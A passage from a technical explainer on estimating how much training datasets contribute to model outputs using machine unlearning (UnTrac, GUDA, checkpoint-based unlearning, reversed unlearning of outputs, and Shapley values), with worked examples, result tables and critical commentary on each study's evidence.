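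The choice of optimiser also matters. Most people who train language models use Adam rather than plain gradient steps (SGD). Adam divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size, which can reverse the ranking of two datasets. Suppose a model has two parameters and the test gradient is (1, 2). Dataset A has the gradient (10, 0) and dataset B has (0.5, 0.5). Under SGD, the dot products with the test gradient are 10 for A and 1.5 for B. Adam's first step is the same size for every parameter with a nonzero gradient, so in units of the learning rate, A moves the parameters by (1, 0) and B by (1, 1). The dot products are then 1 for A and 3 for B.

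Isonuma and Titov tested UnTrac on OPT-125M, the small language model from their experiment with eight text collections, but this time each collection had 40,000 sequences. To estimate a collection's contribution, they ran one pass of gradient ascent over 10,000 of its sequences. They measured the real contribution by retraining without that collection for the same number of steps. The table gives the correlation between estimated and real contributions on three test sets: ToxiGen (toxic statements about minorities), WinoBias (stereotyped gender roles) and TruthfulQA (false answers). TracIn is an attribution method that adds up gradient dot products over several saved states of the model.

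| Method | ToxiGen | WinoBias | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnTrac | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| GradDot | −0.12 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Influence function | −0.07 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| TracIn | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.59 |

UnTrac did best on ToxiGen and WinoBias, and TracIn did best on TruthfulQA. With collections of unequal size, UnTrac's correlations on these three tests were 0.40, 0.52 and 0.25. ToxiGen is the most useful test because it is the only one on which the collections differed much. UnTrac identified the two that stood out, Pile-CC and BookCorpus, which the older methods failed to do. The ToxiGen result is also the most open to doubt, because Isonuma and Titov chose the learning rate and other settings by looking at results on ToxiGen, and because the correlation there was −0.15 with plain SGD in place of Adam.

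Eight collections are too few to tell how accurate the method is. For an ordinary correlation of 0.42 across eight points, a 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.40 to 0.87. Isonuma and Titov acknowledge that eight collections cannot give a statistically significant result, and they average the correlation over subsets of each test set instead. This removes some of the noise from the test examples, but the collections are still the same eight. The experiment shows that unlearning can find an influential collection that a single gradient step misses, but not how often it would do so with other collections. An auditor also can't use a correlation to check whether the estimates are the right size, since doubling all of them would leave it unchanged.

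Gradient ascent can also damage things that a retrained model would keep. If the answers in the forget set are all numbers, raising their loss may teach the model not to answer with numbers, whatever the question. Isonuma and Titov checked for this by fine-tuning T5-XL, a model with three billion parameters, on four small tasks at once. Two of the tasks resembled the test task and two were unrelated to it, and one task in each pair required answers in the same format as the test. They did this for two separate sets of tasks, A and B, and rescaled the contributions so that each method's numbers have a mean of zero and the same spread:

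| Training task | Retraining, A | UnTrac, A | Retraining, B | UnTrac, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar, same format | 1.26 | 1.44 | 1.15 | 1.49 |
| Similar, other format | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| Unrelated, same format | −1.06 | −0.57 | −1.03 | −0.41 |
| Unrelated, other format | −0.89 | −1.21 | −0.96 | −1.25 |

UnTrac put the similar tasks above the unrelated ones in both sets, and Isonuma and Titov conclude that the answer format did not affect it much. That conclusion seems generous, because in both sets UnTrac put the unrelated task with the matching format well above the other unrelated task, while retraining put it slightly below. An auditor using UnTrac would therefore have given that dataset credit for its format.

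Unlearning one text collection took about four hours on a single older graphics processor and required processing 10,000 sequences, compared with 320,000 for a full training run. Since the computation grows with the number of collections, Isonuma and Titov also propose a variant, UnTrac-Inv, which unlearns the test set once instead of unlearning each collection.

### Redirecting an image model to the remaining data

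An auditor can train the model towards what the retrained model would have learned, instead of away from the forget set. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) does this for diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise in many small steps. During training, such a model receives a picture with random noise added and learns to predict the noise.

GUDA estimates how much a group of training pictures, such as all the horses, contributed to one generated picture x. The ideal score would be the log-probability that the model gives to x, but that takes too long to compute for many pictures and models. Murata and colleagues use the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO, a number that the log-probability is never below:

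contribution of group k to x ≈ ELBO(x, full model) − ELBO(x, model after unlearning k)

The forget term comes from ReTrack, an earlier unlearning method. A noisy picture could have come from many different clean ones. A retrained model never trained on horses, so if it receives a noisy horse it treats it as a noisy version of something else. The forget term therefore trains the model to predict a weighted average of the noise that the retained pictures would have needed to produce the same noisy picture:

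target = Σ wᵣ · (x_t − a·xᵣ) / σ, with wᵣ proportional to exp(−‖x_t − a·xᵣ‖² / 2σ²)

x_t is the noisy picture, xᵣ is a retained picture, a is the factor by which the noising process shrinks a picture, and σ is the amount of noise. The weights add up to 1 and are largest for the retained pictures that most resemble the noisy one.

Suppose that pictures consist of a single pixel, with a = 0.8 and σ = 0.6. The forget set contains a picture with the value 0, and its noisy version has the value 1. The noise added was 1/0.6 = 1.67, which ordinary training would teach the model to predict. Two retained pictures have the values 1 and 2, and noise of 0.33 and −1.00 would turn them into the same noisy picture. Averaging these two noise values with weights of 0.61 and 0.39 gives a target of −0.19. A model that predicts −0.19 reconstructs the value 1.39 instead of 0, and 1.39 lies between the two retained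 pictures.

In theory, minimising the forget term is equivalent to training on the retain set alone, if the term is corrected for how often each noisy picture would come up in the retain set. Murata and colleagues leave out this correction and average over only the ten nearest retained pictures, and they have no bound on the resulting error. They also add a preservation term, the squared difference between the noise predictions of the unlearned model and the full model on retained pictures. This term makes training more stable but, as they acknowledge, biases the result away from the exact retrained model.

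The researchers first tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. They trained a full model on all ten classes and ten retrained models, each without one class. The full model skipped a random class in every pass over the data, so all the models took the same number of training steps. The researchers then generated 2,048 pictures, used the retrained models to find the class that contributed most to each, and counted how often methods that need less computation gave the same result. DAS uses gradients to score individual training pictures, and the researchers averaged these scores over each class. The similarity method compares the generated picture with the pictures in each class using CLIP, a model that represents images and text as lists of numbers.

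| Method | Same top class as retraining | Rank correlation, all ten classes | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 0.27 | 2 h 2 min |
| DAS | 71.6% | 0.27 | 35 h 24 min |
| Image similarity | 66.2% | 0.25 | under 1 min |
| GUDA with a different forget term | 61.9% | 0.24 | 1 h 33 min |
| Retraining | (standard) | (standard) | 207 h 47 min |

GUDA's lead over DAS is 23 pictures out of 2,048, which could easily be chance. Its main advantage is speed. Unlearning took 20 passes over the data, while training took 2,400. After the ten unlearning runs, GUDA took 1.6 seconds to score a new picture for all ten classes, compared with 11.6 seconds for DAS. Image similarity was a fairly strong baseline, coming within seven percentage points of GUDA in less than a minute. The choice of forget term changed the result by 11 points, far more than the choice between unlearning and DAS.

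The rank correlations are low for every method, probably partly because most classes contribute almost nothing to any given picture, so their order is largely noise. Murata and colleagues retrained only one model per class, and a second set with other seeds would be needed to measure how much the results of retraining vary from run to run. Whatever the cause, these estimates are good enough to identify the main contributor to a picture but not to divide a payment among ten contributors.

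The choice of score affected the results about as much as the unlearning did. To check the ELBO, Murata and colleagues used a slower method to estimate log-probabilities for the same full and retrained models. The two scores gave the same top class for only 68.3% of the pictures, even though no unlearning was involved. Measured against the log-probabilities, GUDA's top class was correct 64.5% of the time, and its rank correlation fell to 0.19. They also mislabeled 5% of the pictures in each class and retrained everything, and GUDA's agreement with retraining fell to 67.3%.

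Models that draw from written prompts raise a further problem. If an artistic style disappears from the training data, the prompts that describe it disappear too, so there are no retained pictures with such prompts to redirect the model to. Murata and colleagues therefore build an *anchor prompt*, which keeps the object and replaces the style words with those of a retained style. For a picture of the sea in a style called Abstractionism, "dynamic forms, energetic" might become "grayscale, sketchy, soft shading". The forget term trains the model to respond to the original prompt as the full model responds to the anchor:

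forget term = average of ‖unlearned model(x_t, original prompt) − full model(x_t, anchor prompt)‖²

Retained styles with descriptions similar to the removed one are more likely to serve as the anchor. This is a guess about how a retrained model would respond to style words that its training data never used to describe a style.

To test GUDA, they fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 60 styles with 400 pictures each, and estimated the contributions of 16 styles to 320 generated pictures. GUDA's top style matched the standard's for 45.6% of the pictures, compared with 33.8% for image similarity and about 6% for random guessing. The rank correlation over the 16 styles was 0.24. The procedure took 9 hours instead of 46. Choosing the anchor's style at random lowered the match rate to 44.7%, a difference of three pictures, and the rank correlation to 0.10. Deleting the style words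 without replacing them lowered the match rate to 40.0%.

For the comparison model in this test, Murata and colleagues fine-tuned the original Stable Diffusion on the other 59 styles instead of training a model from scratch. One of the 16 styles was Cubism, and Stable Diffusion had almost certainly already trained on Cubist pictures. So the test measures what 400 additional pictures contributed to a model that may already have been able to produce the style. An artist whose work was in the original training data could learn nothing from the test about what that work contributed.

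### Starting from an earlier state of the model

Developers usually save a model's parameters at intervals during training. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Past*, take a state saved before the model met the forget set, train it on the forget set, and subtract the resulting change from the full model:

unlearned model = full model − α · (earlier state trained on the forget set − earlier state)

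The factor α sets how much of the change to subtract, and Rezaei and colleagues can also add a similar change for a sample of retained data. An older method, task vectors, computes the change from the full model. They suspect this works less well because the full model has already learned the forget set, which makes it hard to separate the set's effect from everything else.

They tested the idea on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. OLMo-2-7B, an open language model whose developers publish its saved states, was trained on facts about 200 of these authors and then made to forget 20 of them. Another language model judged whether each of the unlearned model's answers was closest to the true answer, the retrained model's answer or a wrong one. With states saved late in pretraining, the unlearned model matched the retrained one on 42% to 45% of the questions. The match rate was 23% for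 gradient ascent with a preservation term, 26% for task vectors and 30% for NPO, a form of gradient ascent that slows down as the forgotten answers become improbable. With RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activations on the forget set, the model avoided the true answer 92% of the time but matched the retrained model only 8% of the time, often because it refused to answer.

A 45% match may be better than it sounds, because a retrained model can only guess which genre an invented author writes in, and one trained with a different seed might guess differently. The retrained model itself scored 99%, but for that score the judge was comparing its answers with themselves.

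Another of their tests comes closer to measuring a contribution. RESTOR is a benchmark of documents with false statements about well-known people and things. Training Llama-3.1-8B on them lowered its accuracy on 1,051 questions from 64.80% to 44.31%, so their contribution to accuracy was −20.5 percentage points. Subtracting each unlearned model's accuracy from 44.31% gives the contribution an auditor would have reported:

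| Model | Accuracy | Contribution of the false documents |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 64.80% | −20.5 |
| Unlearned from the state just before the documents | 63.95% | −19.6 |
| Unlearned from the state before instruction tuning | 59.40% | −15.1 |
| NPO | 48.45% | −4.1 |
| Task vector | 44.50% | −0.2 |
| Gradient ascent with a preservation term | 26.08% | +18.2 |

Gradient ascent with a preservation term gave the wrong sign for the false documents' effect on accuracy, presumably because it destroyed correct knowledge along with the false. An auditor who relied on it would have reported that the documents raised accuracy by 18 points.

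The best result in the table is much less impressive than it looks, because the false documents were the last thing the model learned, so the state just before them is the retrained model. Training that state on the same documents and subtracting the change from the final model nearly restores it. Using the state before instruction tuning is a fairer test, and it recovered about three quarters of the contribution. With OLMo-2-7B, a state saved some 3.5 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) before the documents still recovered two thirds. These results are much better than those of the other methods, but Rezaei and colleagues set out to test unlearning, and nobody has yet used their method to rank many datasets and compared the ranking with one from retraining. They also chose α for TOFU using a score that counted agreement with the retrained model on some of the questions, and an auditor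 wouldn't have that model.

The method requires a saved state from before the model was trained on the forget set. In an experiment with a smaller Llama model, agreement with the retrained model was 45% when the method used such a state and 37% when it used one saved afterwards. The method therefore suits data that a developer added late, for instance in fine-tuning. If a publisher's articles were scattered throughout pretraining, the only state that predates them all is the random starting point. A developer could instead record every update during training and later subtract those that involved the articles, as an older method called amnesiac unlearning does. Even for OPT-125M, which was trained for 40,000 steps, that would mean storing five trillion numbers.

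### Settings to fix before measuring

An auditor who uses unlearning because retraining is too expensive usually can't check which settings give the right answer, so they have to fix the loss, the optimiser, the learning rate and the stopping point in advance. Each of these choices can change the result.

Different settings may even measure different quantities. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, trained a logistic regression on small pictures of clothing, a model simple enough to compute effects precisely. They ranked the training examples by the effect of one extra gradient step on each, and again by the effect of giving each slightly more weight and letting the model settle at its new minimum. The two rankings were nearly uncorrelated, and taking five steps instead of one hardly changed the first. A short run of gradient ascent can therefore accurately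 measure the effect of a few steps and still be a poor guide to the effect of retraining. The ranking also changed when they measured effects on the model's raw output for the correct class instead of on the loss for a test picture.

The auditor has to choose the forget term and the preservation term in the loss, and the weight between them. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, GUDA's agreement with retraining was 52.0% when the forget term had a tenth of its usual weight and 72.7% at the usual weight. The learning rate mattered less, with agreement staying between 69.9% and 72.9% over a thirtyfold range. UnTrac was more sensitive and became unstable at low learning rates.

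Choosing when to stop is easier when the forget term has a sensible target. GUDA's agreement rose from 61.0% after 10 passes to 72.7% after 20, and was still 71.7% after 50. Gradient ascent has no built-in plateau, and too many steps overshoot the retrained model. Yu and colleagues found that the same procedure usually removes least from whatever the model learned last, so giving every dataset the same number of steps could make a source that arrived late in training look less valuable than it was.

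If the auditor has enough compute for a few retraining runs, it is probably best to retrain without two or three of the groups, choose the unlearning settings that reproduce those results, and apply them unchanged to the rest. Isonuma and Titov similarly tuned on ToxiGen and kept the settings for the other tests, with good results on WinoBias and weak ones on TruthfulQA. Without any retraining, the auditor should at least write the settings down before computing any contributions, because trying both SGD and Adam and then picking the more plausible ranking amounts to choosing which dataset gets the credit.

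## Forgetting an output to find the examples behind it

Unlearning one group at a time is practical for eight text collections or sixteen painting styles, but not for a hundred thousand single pictures. An auditor who wants to know which training examples lie behind an output can reverse the procedure. They make the full model forget the output, then look for the training examples that the altered model fits worse than before. With L for the loss, the estimated contribution of a training example z to an output x is

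L(z, model after forgetting x) − L(z, full model).

This takes one short unlearning run per output, however many training examples there are, and then a pass over the training data to compute the losses. The output was never in the training data, so the model can't literally forget it. But a change that worsens the model's fit to the output should also worsen its fit to the examples from which it learned to produce that output.

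The one-parameter model trained on 2, 4, 6 and 20 illustrates this. Its parameter is 8, so its loss on a new number, 10, is 2. One step of gradient ascent on the 10 with a learning rate of 1/3 moves the parameter to 7.33.

| Training number | Rise in loss on the 10 after retraining without this number | Rise in loss on this number after forgetting the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.00 | 8.22 |
| 6 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
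| 4 | −1.78 | −2.44 |
| 2 | −2.00 | −3.78 |

The numbers are in the same order in both columns, and in both the 20 is the only one that helped the model predict 10. The estimated sizes of the effects are less reliable. Forgetting the 10 gives an estimate of the 20's contribution that is about half the real value, and an estimate of the 2's harm that is nearly double.

### Why the two directions agree for small steps

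As in GradDot, a small ascent step on the training example raises the loss on the output by about η∇L(x) · ∇L(z). A small ascent step on the output gives the same estimate for the rise in loss on the training example, because a dot product has the same value in either order. Influence functions are also symmetric, because the inverse Hessian they place between the two gradients is a symmetric matrix.

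The two directions stop agreeing when the steps are large enough for curvature to matter. For the 20 and the 10, the dot product gives a rise of 8 in both directions. But the parameter moves 0.67 when the model forgets the 10 and 4 when it forgets the 20, and the correction grows with the square of that distance, so the actual rises are 8.2 and 16. Taking many steps usually widens the gap, since the later gradients are computed at different parameters in each direction. Small batches have a similar effect, because a pass over 256 test examples is one step with a single large batch but 256 noisy steps with batches of one.

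The optimiser can break the symmetry even at the first step. In the earlier example with two parameters, the test gradient was (1, 2), and datasets A and B had gradients (10, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). Unlearning each dataset with one Adam step gave A a score of 1 and B a score of 3. Unlearning the test set with one Adam step moves the parameters by (1, 1), which gives A a score of 10 and B a score of 1. The ranking flips because Adam rescales each step using the gradients of the data being unlearned. Rescaling the steps by the same fixed symmetric matrix in both cases would preserve the agreement.

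None of this shows that real retraining is symmetrical. Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* that it roughly is. How much removing training data changes the test loss should correlate with how much adding the test data to training changes the loss on that training data. They tested this by retraining in both directions. For logistic regressions on three sets of small images, the correlation between the two effects for single examples was 0.97 to 0.998, and the rank correlation was 0.73 to 0.90.

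For neural networks, the effect of a single example was too small to distinguish from the noise of training, so they compared 30 groups of images instead and found correlations of 0.86 to 0.98. The test was favourable because they had deliberately mislabelled anywhere from none to all of the images in each group, and almost any measure that responds to wrong labels would have put the groups in roughly the right order. Their theory covers only small changes to the training set.

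Their own method takes a few ascent steps on the test example and then runs every training example through the model without computing its gradient. This saves time and memory, since computing a gradient for one image model took up to 11 times as long as running the model and used five times the memory. When they used test images that were also in the training data, the method ranked the copy first every time on CIFAR-10 and 95% of the time on CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes. The best influence function did so 45% of the time on CIFAR-10. But forgetting an image is almost guaranteed to raise the loss on that same image. The result shows that the method finds copies, which is useful for detecting leaked test data, but it is weak evidence of how well the method ranks other training examples.

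### Forgetting a whole test set

UnTrac-Inv, Isonuma and Titov's variant of UnTrac, applies the reversal to whole datasets. It unlearns the test set, then measures how much the loss rises on each training collection. With eight text collections of equal size, its estimates correlated with retraining at 0.37 on ToxiGen, 0.81 on WinoBias and 0.58 on TruthfulQA. It did slightly worse than UnTrac on ToxiGen and better on the other two, and it needed one unlearning run instead of eight.

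When the collections differed in size, the correlation on WinoBias fell from 0.81 to 0.28. The other two correlations were 0.39 and 0.36. One possible reason is that Isonuma and Titov scored 10,000 sequences from every collection, whether it had 16,000 or 96,000. Removing a large collection changes the mix of training text more than removing a small one, and a score computed from equal samples doesn't account for this difference. UnTrac has the same limitation, and its correlation on WinoBias also fell, from 0.74 to 0.52. With only eight collections, the drop on WinoBias could also be due to chance.

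UnTrac-Inv is sensitive to its settings, roughly as the derivation suggests. Isonuma and Titov put all 256 test examples in one batch and took five steps. On ToxiGen, the estimates were poor throughout the run with batches of one, but with the full batch they improved over the first several steps and then slowly got worse. The choice of optimiser mattered even more. The correlation was 0.38 with Adam, −0.10 with plain gradient steps and −0.23 with RMSProp, a relative of Adam that doesn't average the gradient over steps. UnTrac and UnTrac-Inv should agree under plain gradient steps, and they did, but both failed. Symmetry guarantees that the reversed estimate resembles the forward one, but not that either is correct.

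### Forgetting a generated picture

The most thorough test of the reversal comes from Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*. They wanted to find the training pictures behind a single picture that a diffusion model had generated from a caption. Gradient ascent on that picture needs a preservation term, because otherwise the training pictures that suffered most might have nothing to do with the output. Their objective uses the loss on all N training pictures:

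−L(x, θ) + Σ L(z, θ)

Recomputing that sum at every step would take far too long, so they approximate it. The full model's parameters θ₀ lie near a minimum of the training loss, where the gradient is about zero, so a small move away from them raises the loss quadratically. This gives

−L(x, θ) + (N/2) (θ − θ₀)ᵀ F (θ − θ₀),

where F is the *Fisher information matrix*, which stands in for the Hessian. Wang and colleagues keep only its diagonal: for each parameter, the average squared gradient over the training data. A large entry means that the training pictures depend heavily on that parameter, so moving it incurs a large penalty.

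They minimise this objective with an approximate Newton step,

θ ← θ + (α/N) F⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ),

in which α sets the step size. Dividing by F makes the parameters that matter most to the training pictures move least. Suppose F is 100 for one parameter and 1 for another, and the output's gradient is 1 for both. A plain gradient step moves them equally, whereas the Newton step moves the first a hundredth as far as the second. If both steps raise the output's loss by the same amount, to a first approximation, the plain one incurs about 25 times the penalty.

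Wang and colleagues also update only a small part of the network, the key and value weights in its *cross-attention* layers. In a text-to-image model, these layers connect the words of the caption to regions of the picture. The key weights determine which features match a word, and the value weights determine how the matching regions change.

For the main test, they used 110 pictures generated by a model trained on MSCOCO, a set of 118,287 captioned photographs. For each picture and each attribution method, they removed the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 highest-ranked photographs and retrained the model from scratch. They then measured how much worse the retrained model fitted the generated picture. TRAK and D-TRAK are methods related to the influence function that compress gradients by random projection. DINO, like CLIP, is a network for comparing images.

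| Photographs removed | Rise in loss, 500 removed (thousandths) | 1,000 removed | 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Most similar by DINO | 4.8 | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| Top-ranked by TRAK | 5.2 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| Top-ranked by D-TRAK | 5.4 | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| Top-ranked by unlearning the output | 5.6 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Same, with plain gradient steps and no penalty | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

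The row for random removal shows how much of each figure does not come from the missing photographs. Removing eight times as many random photographs made no difference, so the 3.5 probably arises because the full model generated these pictures and a model from any other training run fits them less well. Subtracting 3.5 leaves 2.1, 3.2 and 6.3 for the photographs that unlearning picked out. Per photograph, the first 500 contributed about four times as much as the last 3,000, but those 3,000 together accounted for half of the total. The influences on one generated picture are apparently spread over thousands of photographs, so a short list of sources would leave most of them out.

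Unlearning the output came first at all three sizes, but its lead over D-TRAK was only 0.1 or 0.2, with standard errors between 0.16 and 0.33, so this is best treated as a tie. Wang and colleagues also measured how much the regenerated picture changed after retraining, because diffusion models trained on the same data tend to produce nearly the same picture from the same starting noise. D-TRAK did better on this measure, since removing the photographs it chose changed the pixels more at every size.

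The method may also be closer to its rivals than its name suggests. On MSCOCO, a single unlearning step was enough. Wang and colleagues show that one small step gives nearly the same scores as an influence function, which extrapolates each photograph's new loss from the gradient instead of computing it directly, as unlearning does.

Without the penalty, the chosen photographs were no better than random ones after either one step or ten. Restricting updates to the key and value weights helped less than the penalty did. Updating the whole network with the penalty gave 5.5, 6.2 and 8.4. In a separate check, plain gradient steps changed the target picture less than the full method did and changed unrelated pictures more.

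Wang and colleagues also tested their method on 20 versions of Stable Diffusion, each given extra training on one or a few known pictures. The method had to find those pictures among 100,000 others. It did about as well as image-comparison networks tuned for this task when the pictures showed an object, and much better when they shared an artist's style. It needed 100 steps in this test. The right answers are known because the researchers chose the extra pictures, but a few pictures used in the last stage of training leave an unusually clear trace.

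Unlearning one output took two minutes, but ranking the photographs behind it also required computing the loss on every training photograph, which took 20 hours on one graphics processor. That was longer than the 16 hours it took to train the model, but far less than the roughly 1.9 million hours needed to retrain it once without each photograph. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) trains an image representation to reproduce the unlearning scores, so that a quick similarity search can replace the pass over the training data. Any errors in those scores will carry over into the search.

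### Music and text

Choi, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*, applied the same update to a text-to-music model they had trained on 115,000 tracks, about 4,356 hours. To check the results without retraining the model, they made it forget 40 of its training tracks, one at a time, and checked whether the forgotten track came first in the ranking.

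Updating only the cross-attention key and value weights, which had worked best for pictures, ranked the forgotten track 103rd on average. Updating all the transformer layers, the main body of the network, ranked it first, so the best choice of weights for one kind of model doesn't carry over to another. The treatment of silence mattered even more. The model pads short tracks with silence to about two minutes, and including that padding gave an average rank of 6,616 because the model mostly forgot silence.

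Ranking first in this test is a minimum requirement, for the same reason as in the search for copies. Choi and colleagues also compared the rankings for 16 generated tracks with those of four other methods, none of which estimates the effect of removing data. The correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.56, which is hard to interpret because perfect agreement with a similarity search would make unlearning unnecessary, and disagreement doesn't reveal which method is right. The experiment shows that the procedure can run at this scale, at about 40 processor-hours per generated track, but not that it finds the training music that influenced the track.

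In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model away from a generated text and another towards it, taking ten steps in each direction with the same Fisher scaling. They score each training passage by the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies. They suggest that the two directions capture complementary signals. Using both directions probably also cancels some of the curvature error. In the one-parameter example, moving away from the 10 and towards it takes the parameter to 7.33 and 8.67. The loss on the 20 differs by 16 between these two values, exactly twice the first-order estimate of 8. However, because the score is an absolute value, a passage that made the text less likely can rank as high as one that made it more likely.

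They tested this on two small GPT-2-style models, one trained on Wikipedia abstracts and the other on books from Project Gutenberg. As their main check, they trained the model for one more step on the highest-ranked passages and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed. With ten Wikipedia passages chosen by their method, the change was 78%, compared with 57% for a keyword search and 9% for random passages. With only one passage, the keyword search did better, with a change of 159% compared with 134% for their method.

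This check is close to circular, because the effect of one extra step is, to first order, a dot product of gradients much like the one the method estimates. The logistic regression by Li and colleagues also suggests that the effect of one extra step can be a poor guide to the effect of retraining. Stronger evidence comes from a small experiment in which Berdoz and colleagues removed the 20, 50 or 100 highest-ranked passages for four texts generated by the Gutenberg model, then retrained. The loss on the texts rose more than when they removed passages selected by a keyword search or two other methods. Four texts from a model trained on two million tokens is still very little evidence, and the method needs two passes over the training data for every text, which they consider impractical for large commercial models.

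### Adding up the scores of a group

The most serious evidence against the reversal comes from Murata and colleagues' test with painting styles. They adapted Wang and colleagues' method to groups by making the model forget each of 320 generated pictures, scoring 20 training pictures from each of the 16 styles, and adding up the scores within each style. The highest-scoring style matched the one found by retraining for only 4.7% of the generated pictures. Guessing would match about 6%, and GUDA, which unlearns the style itself, matched 45.6%.

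Murata and colleagues conclude that unlearning signals for single pictures don't capture the effects of groups. Their result shows that this version is unsuitable for crediting artists, but the evidence doesn't support so general a conclusion. Wang and colleagues built their method to rank single pictures and warned that it ignores interactions within groups. The contributions of single pictures need not add up to the contribution of their style, and scoring only 20 of the 400 pictures in each style added noise.

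Adding up single-picture scores can work. In Murata and colleagues' own test on CIFAR-10, the averaged single-picture scores from DAS did almost as well as GUDA. UnTrac-Inv, which also forgets the test data, had some success with whole text collections.

The styles may have had a more specific problem. The model's fit to some training examples worsens easily whatever it forgets, so a style full of such pictures could rank first for almost every output. Choi and colleagues saw this with music when, under one of their settings, a few very short tracks kept appearing in the results for unrelated pieces. The problem would also be consistent with the rank correlation over all 16 styles, which was 0.15, low but slightly better than the 0.12 for image similarity. An auditor can check for it by counting how often each group ranks first across many different outputs.

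Even with better scores, the reversal would have been the wrong method for this task. It needs a run for every output, while GUDA needs one for every group and can then reuse the altered models. With 320 outputs and 16 groups, the reversal took 158 hours and GUDA took 9, compared with 46 for the retraining that both methods are meant to avoid. Scoring all 400 pictures in each style with the reversal would have taken more than 3,000 hours. The reversal makes sense when an auditor has a few outputs and no idea which of many thousands of examples to suspect. The auditor can then treat the highest-ranked examples as a forget set and measure their contribution directly, by unlearning them or, with enough compute, by retraining without them.

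## Dividing credit among data sources

Leave-one-out fails when two sources contain the same information. Suppose two news agencies supply a developer with the same reports. A model trained on either set, or on both, answers 80% of test questions correctly, compared with 10% for an untrained model. Removing either agency's copy leaves accuracy at 80%, so each agency appears to have contributed nothing, although together they raised accuracy by 70 points. Better unlearning would not help, because retraining the model without one agency's copy gives the same result.

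Leave-one-out can give an example zero value even when the dataset contains no exact copy of it. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) analyses a simplified dataset in which a model needs only one example of each kind, so leave-one-out gives exactly zero value to every example whose kind has at least two members. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) reports the same pattern in a toy dataset of eight points, where only the point with no close neighbours has a non-zero value.

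A leave-one-out value of zero is still correct for some purposes. It tells a developer deciding whether to renew one agency's licence that the model would be no worse without that agency. But leave-one-out is the wrong tool for dividing money between the two agencies, because neither would be paid.

### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a joint gain in 1951. Applied to data, it adds the sources to the training set one at a time in a random order and credits each with the rise in score when it arrives. A source's *Shapley value* is its average credit over all possible orders. Write V(S) for the score of a model trained on the sources in S, and n for the number of sources. The value of source i is then

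φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other sources. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the sources in S come before i. Whichever news agency arrives first gets 70 points and the other gets none, so each has a Shapley value of 35.

The two measures also differ when sources overlap only in part. Suppose accuracy is 80% with all the data, 74% without a certain source, 40% with that source alone and 10% before any training. Leave-one-out gives the source 6 points. Adding the source first raises accuracy by 30 points, from 10% to 40%, and adding it last raises accuracy by 6 points, from 74% to 80%. Its Shapley value is the average of these gains, 18 points. The rest of the data gets the average of 64 and 40, or 52 points, and the two values add up to the total gain of 70 points.

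*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a proposal for pricing training data, lists four properties that make the rule attractive and that no other rule combines: the values add up to the total gain, equivalent sources get equal values, a source that never changes the score gets zero, and values for separate tasks can be added together.

Exact values are difficult to compute because they require scoring a separate model for every subset of the sources, or 256 subsets for eight text collections and 65,536 for sixteen painting styles. Most practitioners therefore sample random orders. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* uses 64 orders and trains small stand-in models instead of the real one. In the example above, a single order gives either 30 or 6, so an average over 64 orders has a standard error of 1.5 points. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes a further shortcut, which is to stop adding data once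 the score barely changes and count the remaining contributions as zero. With sixteen sources, 64 orders can still require up to 961 training runs.

### Forgetting the sources in random order

Unlearning Shapley, a method from 2025, replaces those training runs with unlearning:

1. Draw a random order of the sources.
2. Starting from the full model, forget the sources in that order and measure the score at each stage.
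3. Credit each source with the score just before its removal minus the score just after.
4. Repeat with new orders and average the credits.

Step 3 reverses the usual order of subtraction because sources are being removed instead of added. Subtracting in the usual order would flip the sign and make the most useful source look like the most harmful. If every removal were exact, the average would approach the true Shapley value, since reversing a random order gives another random order.

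The forget term is gradient ascent on the data to be removed. Two preservation terms, each with a weight of 1, limit how much this changes the model. One is the squared distance the parameters have moved, and the other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from the full model's.

A second version is for someone who has only the trained model, a test set and the source in question, such as a publisher with access to the model's parameters. They can't make the model forget data they don't have, so they make it forget their own source and take the fall in score as that source's value. Despite its name, this version estimates the leave-one-out value. In the example it would give 6 rather than 18, and the two identical news agencies would again get nothing. The publisher could obtain the missing half, the 40, by training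 a new model on their source alone.

### How well the estimates agree with retraining

The method's developers tested the second version on CIFAR-10, FMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and text. They split each image dataset at random into ten equal parts. The text came from three sources of a million passages each: Wikipedia articles, web pages, and synthetic textbooks and stories. For text, they trained GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, from scratch. The table gives rank correlations between the estimated values and two results of retraining, and the time for one run of unlearning or training.

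| Dataset | Correlation with exact Shapley values | Correlation with score after retraining without the source | Time to unlearn | Time to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | −0.65 | 23 s | 3 min 8 s |
| FMNIST | 0.16 | −0.19 | 1 s | 20 s |
| Text | 0.14 | −0.54 | 5 min 26 s | 17 h 40 min |

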